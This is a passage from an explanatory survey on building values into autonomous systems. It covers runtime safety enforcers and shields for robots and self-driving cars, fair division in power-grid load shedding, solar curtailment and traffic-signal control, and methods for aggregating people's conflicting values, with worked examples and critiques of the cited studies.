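Now suppose she completes all ten and hurts her shoulder on the last one. SLEEC@run.time uses Troquard's reading of "unless". She did the expected number of repetitions, so the first exception doesn't apply, and neither do the later ones, which depend on it. A minute later the robot shows her the next exercise. On Calinescu's reading, the robot would have alerted the nurse immediately. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order of exceptions so that the robot can distinguish low motivation from injury before it interrupts a session. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software, so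 the enforcer offers no protection if that software misses one.

The enforcer was tested on 750 random combinations of conditions, fed in directly rather than through sensors. It returned the expected obligations in all 750 cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. This is good evidence that the enforcer follows the rules as its developers interpreted them (verification), but little evidence that the resulting behaviour is right (validation). The expected answers relied on the same reading of "unless" as the enforcer, so the test would count showing an injured patient the next exercise as correct. Four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules in interviews, but no patients or nurses were interviewed.

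De Sanctis and colleagues also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. They report that it carried out the right obligations, but don't say how many trials they ran. The prototype doesn't yet handle time limits, so it cannot enforce the one-minute rest.

### How much room to leave the car ahead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which appeared earlier as a model of blame, can also work as an enforcer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology. They start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. They turn it into five rules:

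- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

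If the gap falls below d, the rear car has one response time before it must brake at b_min or harder, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions. The rule works with any planner. The enforcer calculates an upper limit on acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applies the lowest.

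The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| The response takes 1.1 seconds instead of 1 | 59.8 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| The values Maierhofer and colleagues used for German law, with no acceleration | 7 m |

Changing one braking figure from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 20 metres without any change to the road or the cars. Whoever sets this figure is deciding how much risk is acceptable, even though it looks like a technical parameter. The shorter gap is safe only if the car can brake at 6 m/s², which it may not manage on a wet road. The longer gap uses more road space and leaves room for other drivers to cut in. The third row matters for cars that rely on computers elsewhere, the subject of *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive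 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), because any network delay adds to the response time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, instead infers braking and acceleration limits from how surrounding vehicles have moved, partly to avoid excessive caution. This is reasonable for prediction, but a safety standard set this way would reflect existing habits, including those of drivers who follow too closely.

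*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) stresses that the guarantee also requires other road users to follow the RSS rules. RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash, not that nobody will be hurt.

### Repairing illegal plans

According to *REDriver* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), early enforcers for cars checked simple properties, such as whether a collision was coming, and responded with emergency braking. The paper's own enforcer checks planned trajectories against Chinese traffic law and adjusts those likely to break it. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with German traffic rules written in temporal logic.

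When the car's monitor finds that a plan will break a rule, it calculates the last moment at which the car could leave the plan and still comply. The car keeps the plan up to that moment. For the part after it, the software works out which positions the car can legally reach and finds a smooth path through them. Changing only part of the plan is quicker than starting again, and sudden new plans can confuse other drivers.

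In tests on 150 traffic scenarios, the success rate depended on the rule:

| Rule broken by the original plan | Repaired | Replanned from scratch (better of two methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Stopping at a stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% |
| Giving way at an intersection | 75.0% | 33.3% |

A repair took 114 milliseconds on average. Some failures were unavoidable because the recorded situation left the car no legal option. But the enforcer did worst on giving way, the rule in the table that most directly protects other people at a junction. Lin and colleagues say the car needs a separate fail-safe for when a repair fails.

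They also tested the system on EDGAR, the Munich research vehicle. When its planner ignored a stop line, the enforcer stopped the car before the line. The rule required a 3-second stop, but the car waited about 5 seconds because processing the sensor data slowed the computer. Waiting too long at a line is harmless, but the same slowdown could delay a repair needed to keep a pedestrian safe.

Translating traffic law into logic takes experts a lot of work, so the monitor in the Chinese competition used requirements that a language model derived from the legal text. On a separate set of scenarios, these requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 means the same words as requirements written by people. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported in the competition. This accuracy seems good enough for a monitor whose findings people review, but not for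 one that takes over the steering.

### Shields for learned behaviour

Software that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it. A shield estimates the risk of each available action and removes those above a threshold before the software chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple simulated world where an agent can slip into lava. With the threshold at 1% or 0.1%, the agent kept away from the lava and soon earned high rewards, with only a few safety violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, so someone who looked only at its reward could have thought it was safe. Someone has to choose the threshold, which serves the same purpose as R_max in the Munich planner.

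Risks are harder to calculate for a moving body than for a grid of squares. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of how the machine moves and relies on a backup controller that can return the machine to safety. If an action might put the machine beyond recovery, the backup takes over. In an easy standard test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the shielded system stayed safe with probability 1.000, as did CPO, a method that builds the safety limit into training. PPO-Lag, another such method, reached 0.910.

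Guaranteeing safety with a shield can leave the learned behaviour unused. In a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed safe and earned the full reward for staying upright, but the backup controlled it throughout. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a different shield, leaves fast-changing, continuous environments, which include streets, to future work.

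### A robot with two people to save

Enforcement by prediction can fail even when each prediction is good, as an experiment by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) shows. *Towards an Ethical Robot* describes a small wheeled robot equipped with a simulator of itself and its surroundings. A second robot played a human heading for a hole she couldn't see. Every half second, the simulator tested about 30 possible actions for the first robot and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next 10 seconds. If every action left the human equally safe, the robot took one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action least dangerous for her, even at the risk of a collision.

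With one "human", the robot succeeded in every run by driving into her path and making her turn away. The researchers then added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, gives the results of 33 runs:

| "Humans" saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had enough time to save one of them. In the failed runs, it started towards one, detected the danger to the other, changed course and reached neither in time. Winfield and colleagues had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even a rule to pick one at random and stick with the choice would probably have saved one of them every time.

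In an earlier Robohub post, Winfield calls the simulator a "governor" that rules out some of the robot's actions. Such a veto works well when one option is clearly bad, but here both rescues were good, and the robot needed something to make it finish the one it had started.

### What an enforcer can miss

An enforcer can act only on what the sensors detect. SLEEC@run.time relies on the robot's own perception, so if the camera misses something, the planner and the enforcer both miss it too. RSS cannot keep a safe distance from a cyclist the car hasn't detected. The tests mostly avoid this problem. De Sanctis and colleagues supplied the conditions directly, and Winfield's robot received everyone's position from an external tracking system.

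When an enforcer rejects every plan, the machine usually stops, which can itself do harm. Besides the robotaxi that blocked medics in Austin, *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* mentions one run by the Chinese company Baidu that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. An enforcer therefore has to treat stopping as an action with its own risks, much as the rulebook for passing an obstacle counted blockage as a violation.

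Some values also concern patterns over time, so no single action breaks them. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) points out that even a fair decision-maker can produce an unfair run of decisions. Its examples are adverts and loans, but a robotaxi fleet has the same problem when two districts compete for the next free car. If a dispatcher tossed a fair coin for each car, one of the two districts would get fewer than 8 of the first 20 cars about a quarter of the time, and people there would wait longer.

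A simple fairness shield intervenes only when a decision would break a limit. Suppose each district should get between 40% and 60% of the cars, and district A has received 40 of the first 100. Sending the next car to B would push A's share below 40%, so the shield sends it to A instead. Cano and colleagues prefer a gentler shield that overrides some decisions at random, more often as the imbalance grows. One formula they allow sets the probability of an override at 3(s − 0.5)², where s is A's share so far. When A's share is 40%, the shield would redirect 3% of the cars meant for B, and at 30% it would redirect 12%. They prove that a suitable shield of this kind keeps the share within its limits with high probability and brings it to the target in the long run.

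*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a trusted third party could run such a shield without knowing how the underlying system works, because the shield needs only the record of decisions. A city could in principle run one for a taxi company. The correction still falls on individuals, so a passenger in district B may lose a car because earlier passengers there were lucky. People might accept that for taxi rides, but nobody should accept random overrides of a decision to brake.

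## How do values enter the control of power grids and traffic signals?

Automated controllers of power grids and traffic signals divide electricity, green-light time and inconvenience among thousands of people, most of whom never notice that a machine made the decision. As in robotaxi dispatch, there is a constant risk that individually fair decisions will add up to an unfair pattern. Every red light makes somebody wait, so a signal controller's values show in who waits, how often and for how long.

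### Dividing 12 megawatts

Suppose a grid has 12 MW left for two districts that want 10 MW and 8 MW. An operator could divide it in several ways:

- Efficiency means getting the largest total benefit from the power. If a megawatt counts for more in the first district, perhaps because of its factories, that district gets its full 10 MW and the second gets 2.
- Proportional sharing gives both districts the same fraction of what they want. That fraction is 12/18, so they get 6.67 and 5.33 MW.
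- Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, which gives each district 6 MW. If the second wanted only 4 MW, it would get all 4 and the first would get 8.

Efficiency depends on someone's estimate of what power is worth, and an estimate based on willingness to pay favours the rich. Proportional sharing rewards a district for exaggerating its needs. Max-min fairness between districts can be unfair to the people in them, since giving each district 6 MW means half as much per person in a district with twice the population. With more than two districts, max-min also leaves open how to treat all but the worst-off district. *Leximin*, the rule in *Fairly Wired* (2025), settles this by maximising the outcome for the worst-off district first, then for the second-worst-off, and so on.

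Alpha-fairness, which Mo and Walrand proposed in 2000 for data networks, turns the choice into a dial. The controller picks the shares x that maximise

Σ wᵢ · xᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where wᵢ is the weight of district i. At α = 1 the formula becomes Σ wᵢ log xᵢ. As α rises, extra power counts for less and less in a district that already has plenty. If a megawatt counts twice as much in the first district (weights of 2 and 1), the shares are:

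| α | First district | Second district | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (efficiency) | 10 MW | 2 MW | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9.6 MW | 2.4 MW | 2% |
| 1 | 8 MW | 4 MW | 9% |
| 2 | 7 MW | 5 MW | 14% |
| Towards infinity (max-min) | 6 MW | 6 MW | 18% |

Engineers call the result at α = 1 "proportional fairness", a confusing name because the result matches proportional sharing only if the weights equal the two demands, 10 and 8. The last column shows what *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the price of fairness, the efficiency given up for a fairer outcome. It would be zero here if a megawatt counted equally in both districts, since every division delivers 12 MW, but on a real grid it also depends on the wires.

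### Who lost power in Texas

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas while demand for heating soared. Grid operators ordered load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the grid from collapse. In a rotating outage, utilities disconnect one group of circuits, restore it after a while and disconnect another, so that each group is without power for only part of the time. In Texas, more than 4.5 million customers lost power, some for days.

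Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images to work out who lost power. They compared the lights on the storm nights with about a year of earlier images, and counted a patch roughly 450 metres across as cut off if it was much darker than usual. Their estimates closely matched figures from Austin's utility. In the neighbourhoods with the largest share of minority residents, 33% of people had lost power, compared with 18–19% in mostly white ones.

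Poverty doesn't explain this gap. At every income level, 22–24% of people were without power, and in the statistical models richer areas were somewhat more likely to lose it. The link between outages and minority share changed considerably when the models controlled for county, so part of the gap probably reflects which counties had the most outages.

Hospitals are another possible explanation. Texas law gives priority to areas with critical facilities, and The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that neighbourhoods in Austin kept their power if they shared a circuit with one. Hardly anyone would oppose this rule, but it also benefits people who live near a hospital. However, a critical facility lowered an area's chance of an outage by only about 16%, too little to account for the disparity. Shah et al. make no claim about its cause, and satellite data can't show whether an outage came from a deliberate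 disconnection or a fallen line.

*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) looked only at Harris County, which includes Houston, and found that low-income areas also suffered larger and longer outages. It used phone activity to measure outages because the researchers could not get detailed outage records. Phone activity also drops when people leave home or can't charge their phones, so it may partly measure how well people coped. The two studies agree about minority areas, but the evidence on income is unsettled.

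### What fairer load shedding would cost

The Texas data come from a running grid, but they can't show what a more even division would have cost. Researchers have estimated that only in simulation. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) starts with a program that minimises the total power shed after a disaster, and adds one constraint:

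(1 − ε + ε√n) · √(Σ dᵢ²) ≤ Σ dᵢ

Here n is the number of customers, dᵢ is the power that customer i loses, and ε sets the required fairness, from 0 to 1. Suppose four customers lose a total of 8 MW. If one customer loses all of it, the square root is 8 and the constraint holds only at ε = 0. If each loses 2 MW, the square root is 4 and the constraint holds even at ε = 1.

The researchers tested this on a standard model grid with 11 customers and 9,765 combinations of five broken lines. At ε = 0.9, fairness accounted for only a small part of the power shed, at most about 4%. But in 1,715 of the scenarios no solution was that fair, and in 9,131 exact equality was impossible. For example, a customer who uses 5 MW can't lose 20 MW, even if broken lines force a larger neighbour to lose that much. The researchers also tried a parameter similar to α, and in most scenarios raising it did not steadily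 make the losses more equal.

The constraint equalises the megawatts each district loses, which is another idea of fairness. Our two districts are together 6 MW short, so each would lose 3 MW, leaving them with 7 and 5. The smaller district would lose a larger fraction of its demand.

*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) also found that spreading the cuts only marginally increased the total. Operators have to shed load before failures spread, so slow computation is a practical obstacle. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) trained software that computes a fairness-aware solution within milliseconds, again on test systems. Fairer cuts therefore seem to add little to the total in models, but these studies don't show how such a controller would perform in a real emergency.

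### Solar panels at the end of the line

Curtailment means making some homes produce less solar power when a grid has more than its wires can carry. Rooftop panels that export power raise the voltage on their street. An inverter, the box that connects the panels to the grid, measures the voltage and reduces output when it gets too high. According to UNSW's *CER integration independent review* (2023), the default settings in an Australian standard start this reduction at 253 volts, with a cut-off at 260.

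Homes with the same setting can get different results. *Computation of Price Signals for Controlling Flexible Prosumers in Distribution Grids* (2026) explains that homes further along the line typically lose more because their exports affect the voltage more.

A made-up example shows how much power is wasted when homes share cuts equally. Two homes each have 5 kW to export. Each kilowatt raises the voltage by 0.5 volts if it comes from the near home and by 1 volt if it comes from the far one. Together they would raise it by 7.5 volts, and the limit is a rise of 5 volts. Cutting 2.5 kW at the far home solves the problem, whereas the near home would have to cut all 5 kW. A controller that minimises waste therefore makes the whole cut at the far home. Equal cuts would take 1.67 kW from each home, or 3.33 kW in total. That wastes an extra 0.83 kW, about 11% of the 7.5 kW the two homes could otherwise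 export.

Simulations show the same pattern. In *Reducing the Unfairness of Coordinated Inverter Dispatch in PV-Rich Distribution Networks* (2020), a central controller cut solar output most at the last six homes on the line, and giving fairness more weight spread the cuts more evenly.

Field data confirm that the losses are uneven, but not that distance is the reason. *Distributed PV, battery storage curtailment in low-voltage networks* (pv magazine, 2023) describes Australian data in which homes with solar panels lost 1.5% of their output on average, but some lost up to 25%. The researchers blamed faulty wiring and high voltage settings at local substations. They also suspected that some of these homes were near the end of the line, but had no location data to check. The Australian PV Institute (APVI, 2022) reported on 500 sites in Adelaide, where automatic disconnection reduced output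 by 0.35% on average and by around 20% at the worst site. An operator who saw only that average could easily conclude that there was no problem.

### What is a household entitled to?

"Equal treatment" of solar homes can mean several things. Suppose home A generates 10 kW and uses 2, home B generates 6 kW and uses 4, and the line can take 6 kW of exports from any combination of the two:

| What the rule equalises | A exports | B exports |
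|---|---|---|
| Fraction of output kept | 5.5 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Fraction of surplus exported | 4.8 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Export limit | 4 kW | 2 kW |
| Kilowatts lost | 6 kW | 0 kW |

Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, show that all four rules follow one formula. Each home gets the same fraction λ of the distance from a guaranteed minimum to an ideal:

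λ = (what the home gets − its minimum) / (its ideal − its minimum)

If a home's minimum is zero, it has no special claim to the power it uses itself, but if the minimum equals its own use, it shares only its surplus. The designer has to decide what households are entitled to before the formula can be used to divide the power. The formula doesn't compare how much a kilowatt is worth to different families, which Matt and colleagues consider an advantage because nobody knows those values.

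In a simulation of six rules on a small Swiss grid, the rule that wasted the least power was very unequal, and who lost out depended on distance from the substation.

Simply minimising a measure of inequality can also go wrong, in the same way as the Munich planner's equality term. The Gini index of two shares is their difference divided by their sum, so shares of 1 and 1 score 0, meaning perfect equality, while 2 and 1 score 1/3. *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024) uses this index to judge how evenly a learned controller spreads its cuts.

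### Whose delay counts at a traffic light?

Learned signal controllers get their timings from reinforcement learning in simulation, so their priorities depend on the reward function. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 studies of such controllers, and only two included pedestrians in the reward. The rest rewarded outcomes such as shorter queues and more vehicles getting through. Under that kind of reward, a pedestrian can wait five minutes without lowering the controller's score. If the reward counts vehicles, a full bus also counts the same as a car with one person in it.

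Zhang and colleagues count people instead of vehicles. At each moment, their controller loses a point for every person in a delayed vehicle and every pedestrian waiting to cross. Suppose a bus with 40 passengers is waiting on one street and 20 cars carrying 24 people are waiting on another. Counting people favors the bus by 40 to 24, even though counting vehicles would favor the cars by 20 to 1.

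They simulated three intersections in Melbourne. These are the average delays in the rush hour:

| Signal control | Per vehicle | Per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings based on vehicle numbers | 311 s | 304 s |
| Fixed timings with a "green wave" for the main road | 258 s | 309 s |
| CMRM, another learned controller | 238 s | 57 s |
| The controller that counts people | 134 s | 72 s |

Pedestrians and drivers both do far better than under fixed timings, so counting pedestrians need not slow traffic. But fixed timings can't react to changing traffic, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the new reward. The vehicle averages combine buses with cars, which hides how much bus passengers gained.

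Counting everyone equally also favours the larger group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their controller put vehicles first in a quieter scenario because far more people were in vehicles than on foot. Another weakness of adding up delay is that one person waiting 300 seconds counts the same as 300 people waiting one second. A city that wanted to protect a lone pedestrian would need a limit on the longest wait, which is closer to max-min fairness. Although cyclists appear in the paper's picture of the street, the reward has terms only for pedestrians and people in vehicles.

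### Side streets

Most cities with adaptive signals don't use learned controllers. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older systems, SCOOT and SCATS, together control more than 60,000 intersections. Both systems measure how fully traffic uses each green light and give more time to the busiest direction, which tends to favour main roads.

The details of this logic are trade secrets, so Riehl and colleagues reconstructed it from published descriptions and simulated five intersections in Esslingen, Germany. They then changed the rule so that a busy direction gains less green time when vehicles on the other approaches have waited long. The average delay fell from 127 to 114 seconds, and 2.8% more vehicles got through. Making the rule fairer seemed to improve traffic flow, which is possible if the original rule was wasting green time.

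The benefit to side streets is less certain. The median delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for drivers from side streets and from 115 to 98 for those from the main road, so the gap grew. In another table in the same paper, the gap in average delay shrank from about 6 seconds to 2, but both groups waited longer than before. These results are hard to reconcile, and a city should want a clearer answer before it changes its signals.

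A second version briefly shortens a green light to help someone who has just missed theirs, then gives the time back in the next cycle. It cut the longest delay from 878 to 808 seconds, which is still over 13 minutes, and left the average delay almost unchanged.

### When controllers meet each other

Controllers that each serve their owners well can still cause trouble together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, describe an electric car whose battery manager charges slowly to make the battery last, while the wall charger tries to charge fast when power is cheap. Buildings that keep adjusting their own heating and appliances can disrupt a utility's forecasts. Energy managers that set prices could also learn to keep them high without any agreement, for example because they all use recommendations from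 the same data service.

These are thought experiments, but such problems can easily arise. If 50 homes share a transformer rated at 200 kW and each starts a 7 kW car charger when the night tariff begins, the chargers draw 350 kW together, overloading it even though each one is working correctly.

Li and colleagues want controllers to develop shared norms as they interact, for instance through penalties for hoarding a resource. They admit that such norms may never settle, which is a serious drawback for a grid that has to stay balanced every second. In *Computation of Price Signals*, a central authority, the local grid operator, instead calculates prices that steer each home's controller, including a term that makes the homes' costs more equal. This approach is easier to supervise, but it leaves the operator to decide how much weight to give equality.

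### Who may set the rule?

Several bodies each set some of the rules for controlling a power grid. Texas legislators gave hospitals priority. A standards committee chose the 253-volt threshold for solar inverters. The British operator UK Power Networks chose proportional cuts for a three-year pilot that offered connections to 50 MW of local generation, according to *Game-theoretic modeling of curtailment rules and network investments with distributed generation* (2019). The drawback of proportional cuts is that every generator in the scheme has to cut back each time the grid is full.

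Legal requirements can also conflict. Matt and colleagues note that some laws require operators to waste as little renewable power as possible, while others forbid discrimination in access to the grid. On a long street, the rule that wastes the least power cuts the most output from the homes at the far end. An operator can't resolve that conflict with better software, so a regulator should decide what each home is entitled to and publish the decision.

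People need to be able to see a rule's results as well as the rule itself. During the Texas blackouts, utilities did not have to report whom they disconnected or why, according to E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*. Austin's utility later released figures by postcode, and E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* used them to confirm that parts of East Austin had lost power at a higher rate than downtown, as residents had already seen in photographs of the skyline.

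## What can be done when people disagree about values, or change their minds?

A regulator who decides what each solar household is entitled to will disappoint the households that wanted a different rule. Different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. The same taxi has to serve a passenger who puts punctuality first and a resident who puts obeying the law first. Passing laws differ between California and North Carolina, and the Moral Machine's country clusters suggest that values differ between countries, but a car can load new settings at a border. The same person may also want one thing for everyone and another for themselves.

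### What buyers want and what the public wants

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, report six online surveys of 182 to 451 US residents each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

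The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars and 33 as a choice for the respondents' own cars.

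A made-up example shows why this is a trap. Suppose everyone in a town spends time both in cars and on foot. If all the cars protect their passengers, each person has a risk of 1 as a passenger and 10 as a pedestrian, for a total of 11. If all the cars minimise casualties, the risks are 2 and 4, for a total of 6, so everyone is better off. But choosing a protective car still lowers a buyer's own total by 1, whatever the neighbours drive. If every buyer chooses one, everyone's total is 11.

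Governments often solve such problems by making everyone cooperate, but the participants disliked that too. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the switch to safer cars.

That warning depends on what people in 2015 said they would buy after reading about a car that might kill them and their child. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) advises against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car. The sacrifice may be much smaller in ordinary driving. In the first Munich simulations, the planner that counted everyone's risk put its own car in about as much danger as the selfish planner did.

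### Averaging value systems

When the disagreement is between people, one option is to calculate a compromise. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, choose the group value system that lies closest to everyone's own. If person i gives a value the weight xᵢ and has influence wᵢ, the group's weight x is the number that minimises

[ Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x|^p ]^(1/p)

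This is called ℓp-regression, and p controls how much large disagreements count. Suppose three stakeholders with equal influence give privacy the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0:

| p | Group's weight | What it makes as small as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (the median) | Total distance: 0.1 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 (the mean) | Total squared distance: 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.38 |
| ∞ | 0.6 (the midpoint of the extremes) | Largest distance: 0.4 |

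With p = 1, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian, the third stakeholder could want 0.4 instead of 1.0 without changing the result, so a majority can ignore an outlier. With p = ∞, which they call egalitarian, the result would still be 0.6 even if a thousand more people who wanted 0.2 joined. The formula doesn't determine p, so whoever picks it has to choose between favouring the majority and favouring the person furthest from it.

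The settings also differ in how much a stakeholder can gain by exaggerating. If the first stakeholder falsely reports 0 instead of 0.2, the result moves closer to the 0.2 they want, falling from 0.6 to 0.5 with p = ∞ and from 0.5 to 0.43 with p = 2. With p = 1, it stays at 0.3.

Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with survey data from 34 European countries. They treat the share of people who consider religion important as a country's weight on religiosity, and the rest as its weight on permissiveness. These are the combined weights on religiosity:

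| | p = 1 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Every country has equal influence | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| Influence depends on population | 0.444 | 0.580 |

With p = 1, counting by population reverses the order of the two values. The narrow preference for religiosity in the first row is arbitrary. Seventeen countries are below one half and seventeen above, so any number from 0.48 to 0.51 would satisfy the formula equally well. With p = ∞, the answer is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no effect.

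People may also mean opposite things by the same value. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, describe two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A compromise would rank security first but define it in a way that neither accepts. Likewise, one of the two drivers shows consideration for a cyclist by hanging back and the other by getting past quickly, and averaging the two approaches could leave the taxi hovering just behind the bicycle. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value into two, or leaving it out of the compromise when interpretations differ too much.

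### Letting learned models vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, combine judgements about outcomes instead. They used about 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, and their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a set of weights for each voter, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their ages. The weights give every possible outcome a score.
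3. Average the voters' weights into one summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues use the vote only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

Different voting rules often pick different winners, but they agree under the summary model. This model assumes that a voter's score for each outcome is an average plus random variation, with the same spread for every outcome. If outcome a has a higher average than b, any ranking with a above b is then at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that every rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest average, so the car only has to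 find that outcome.

The averaging in step 3 has already settled the real conflict between voters. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine this step with a simplified population of two groups, where everyone within a group agrees. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. By their formulas, a 30% minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases as disagreement grows, from about 28% at 60° to 26% at 90° and 13% at 150°.

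Strategic answers make this worse, because the majority can exaggerate its reported weights to cancel out the minority's. Whenever both groups settle on fixed answers, the majority wins every dispute. Millions of website visitors are unlikely to coordinate, but an organised campaign could. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) also mentions the risk that people vote several times.

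As an alternative, Feffer and colleagues discuss picking a random person for each decision and following that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying, but pedestrians could not predict what the car would do. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps a separate model of each voter and uses voting rules meant to give minorities a fair share over a series of decisions. Each visitor had made only 13 comparisons, too few to model individuals accurately. The experiment therefore used countries as voters, which hides any minority within a country.

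*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a deeper objection, that people's preferences are facts about them, and combining those facts doesn't make the result right. Noothigattu and colleagues offer voting as an approximation because even ethicists can't agree on the true principles. That defence is reasonable when deciding how many seconds a vehicle should wait to avoid crossing a painted line, but no vote could justify giving some people's lives less protection.

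### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose three people rank what the taxi behind the cyclist should do:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wait | Overtake | Take another road |
| Ben | Overtake | Take another road | Wait |
| Cleo | Take another road | Wait | Overtake |

Two of the three prefer waiting to overtaking, two prefer overtaking to taking another road, and two prefer taking another road to waiting, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

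The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method can turn individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers a to b, so does the group.
- The group's order of a and b depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

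The theorem implies that each method has to give up a condition or use more information than rankings, not that collective decisions are impossible or that all methods are equally bad. Noothigattu and colleagues' system does both. Its summary model gives each outcome one average score, and scores can't form a cycle, so the model excludes populations like Ana, Ben and Cleo. The averaging step also uses the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow's rankings leave out. If all three people give their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points, every option ties at 3 points. If Ana cares slightly more about waiting, the taxi waits.

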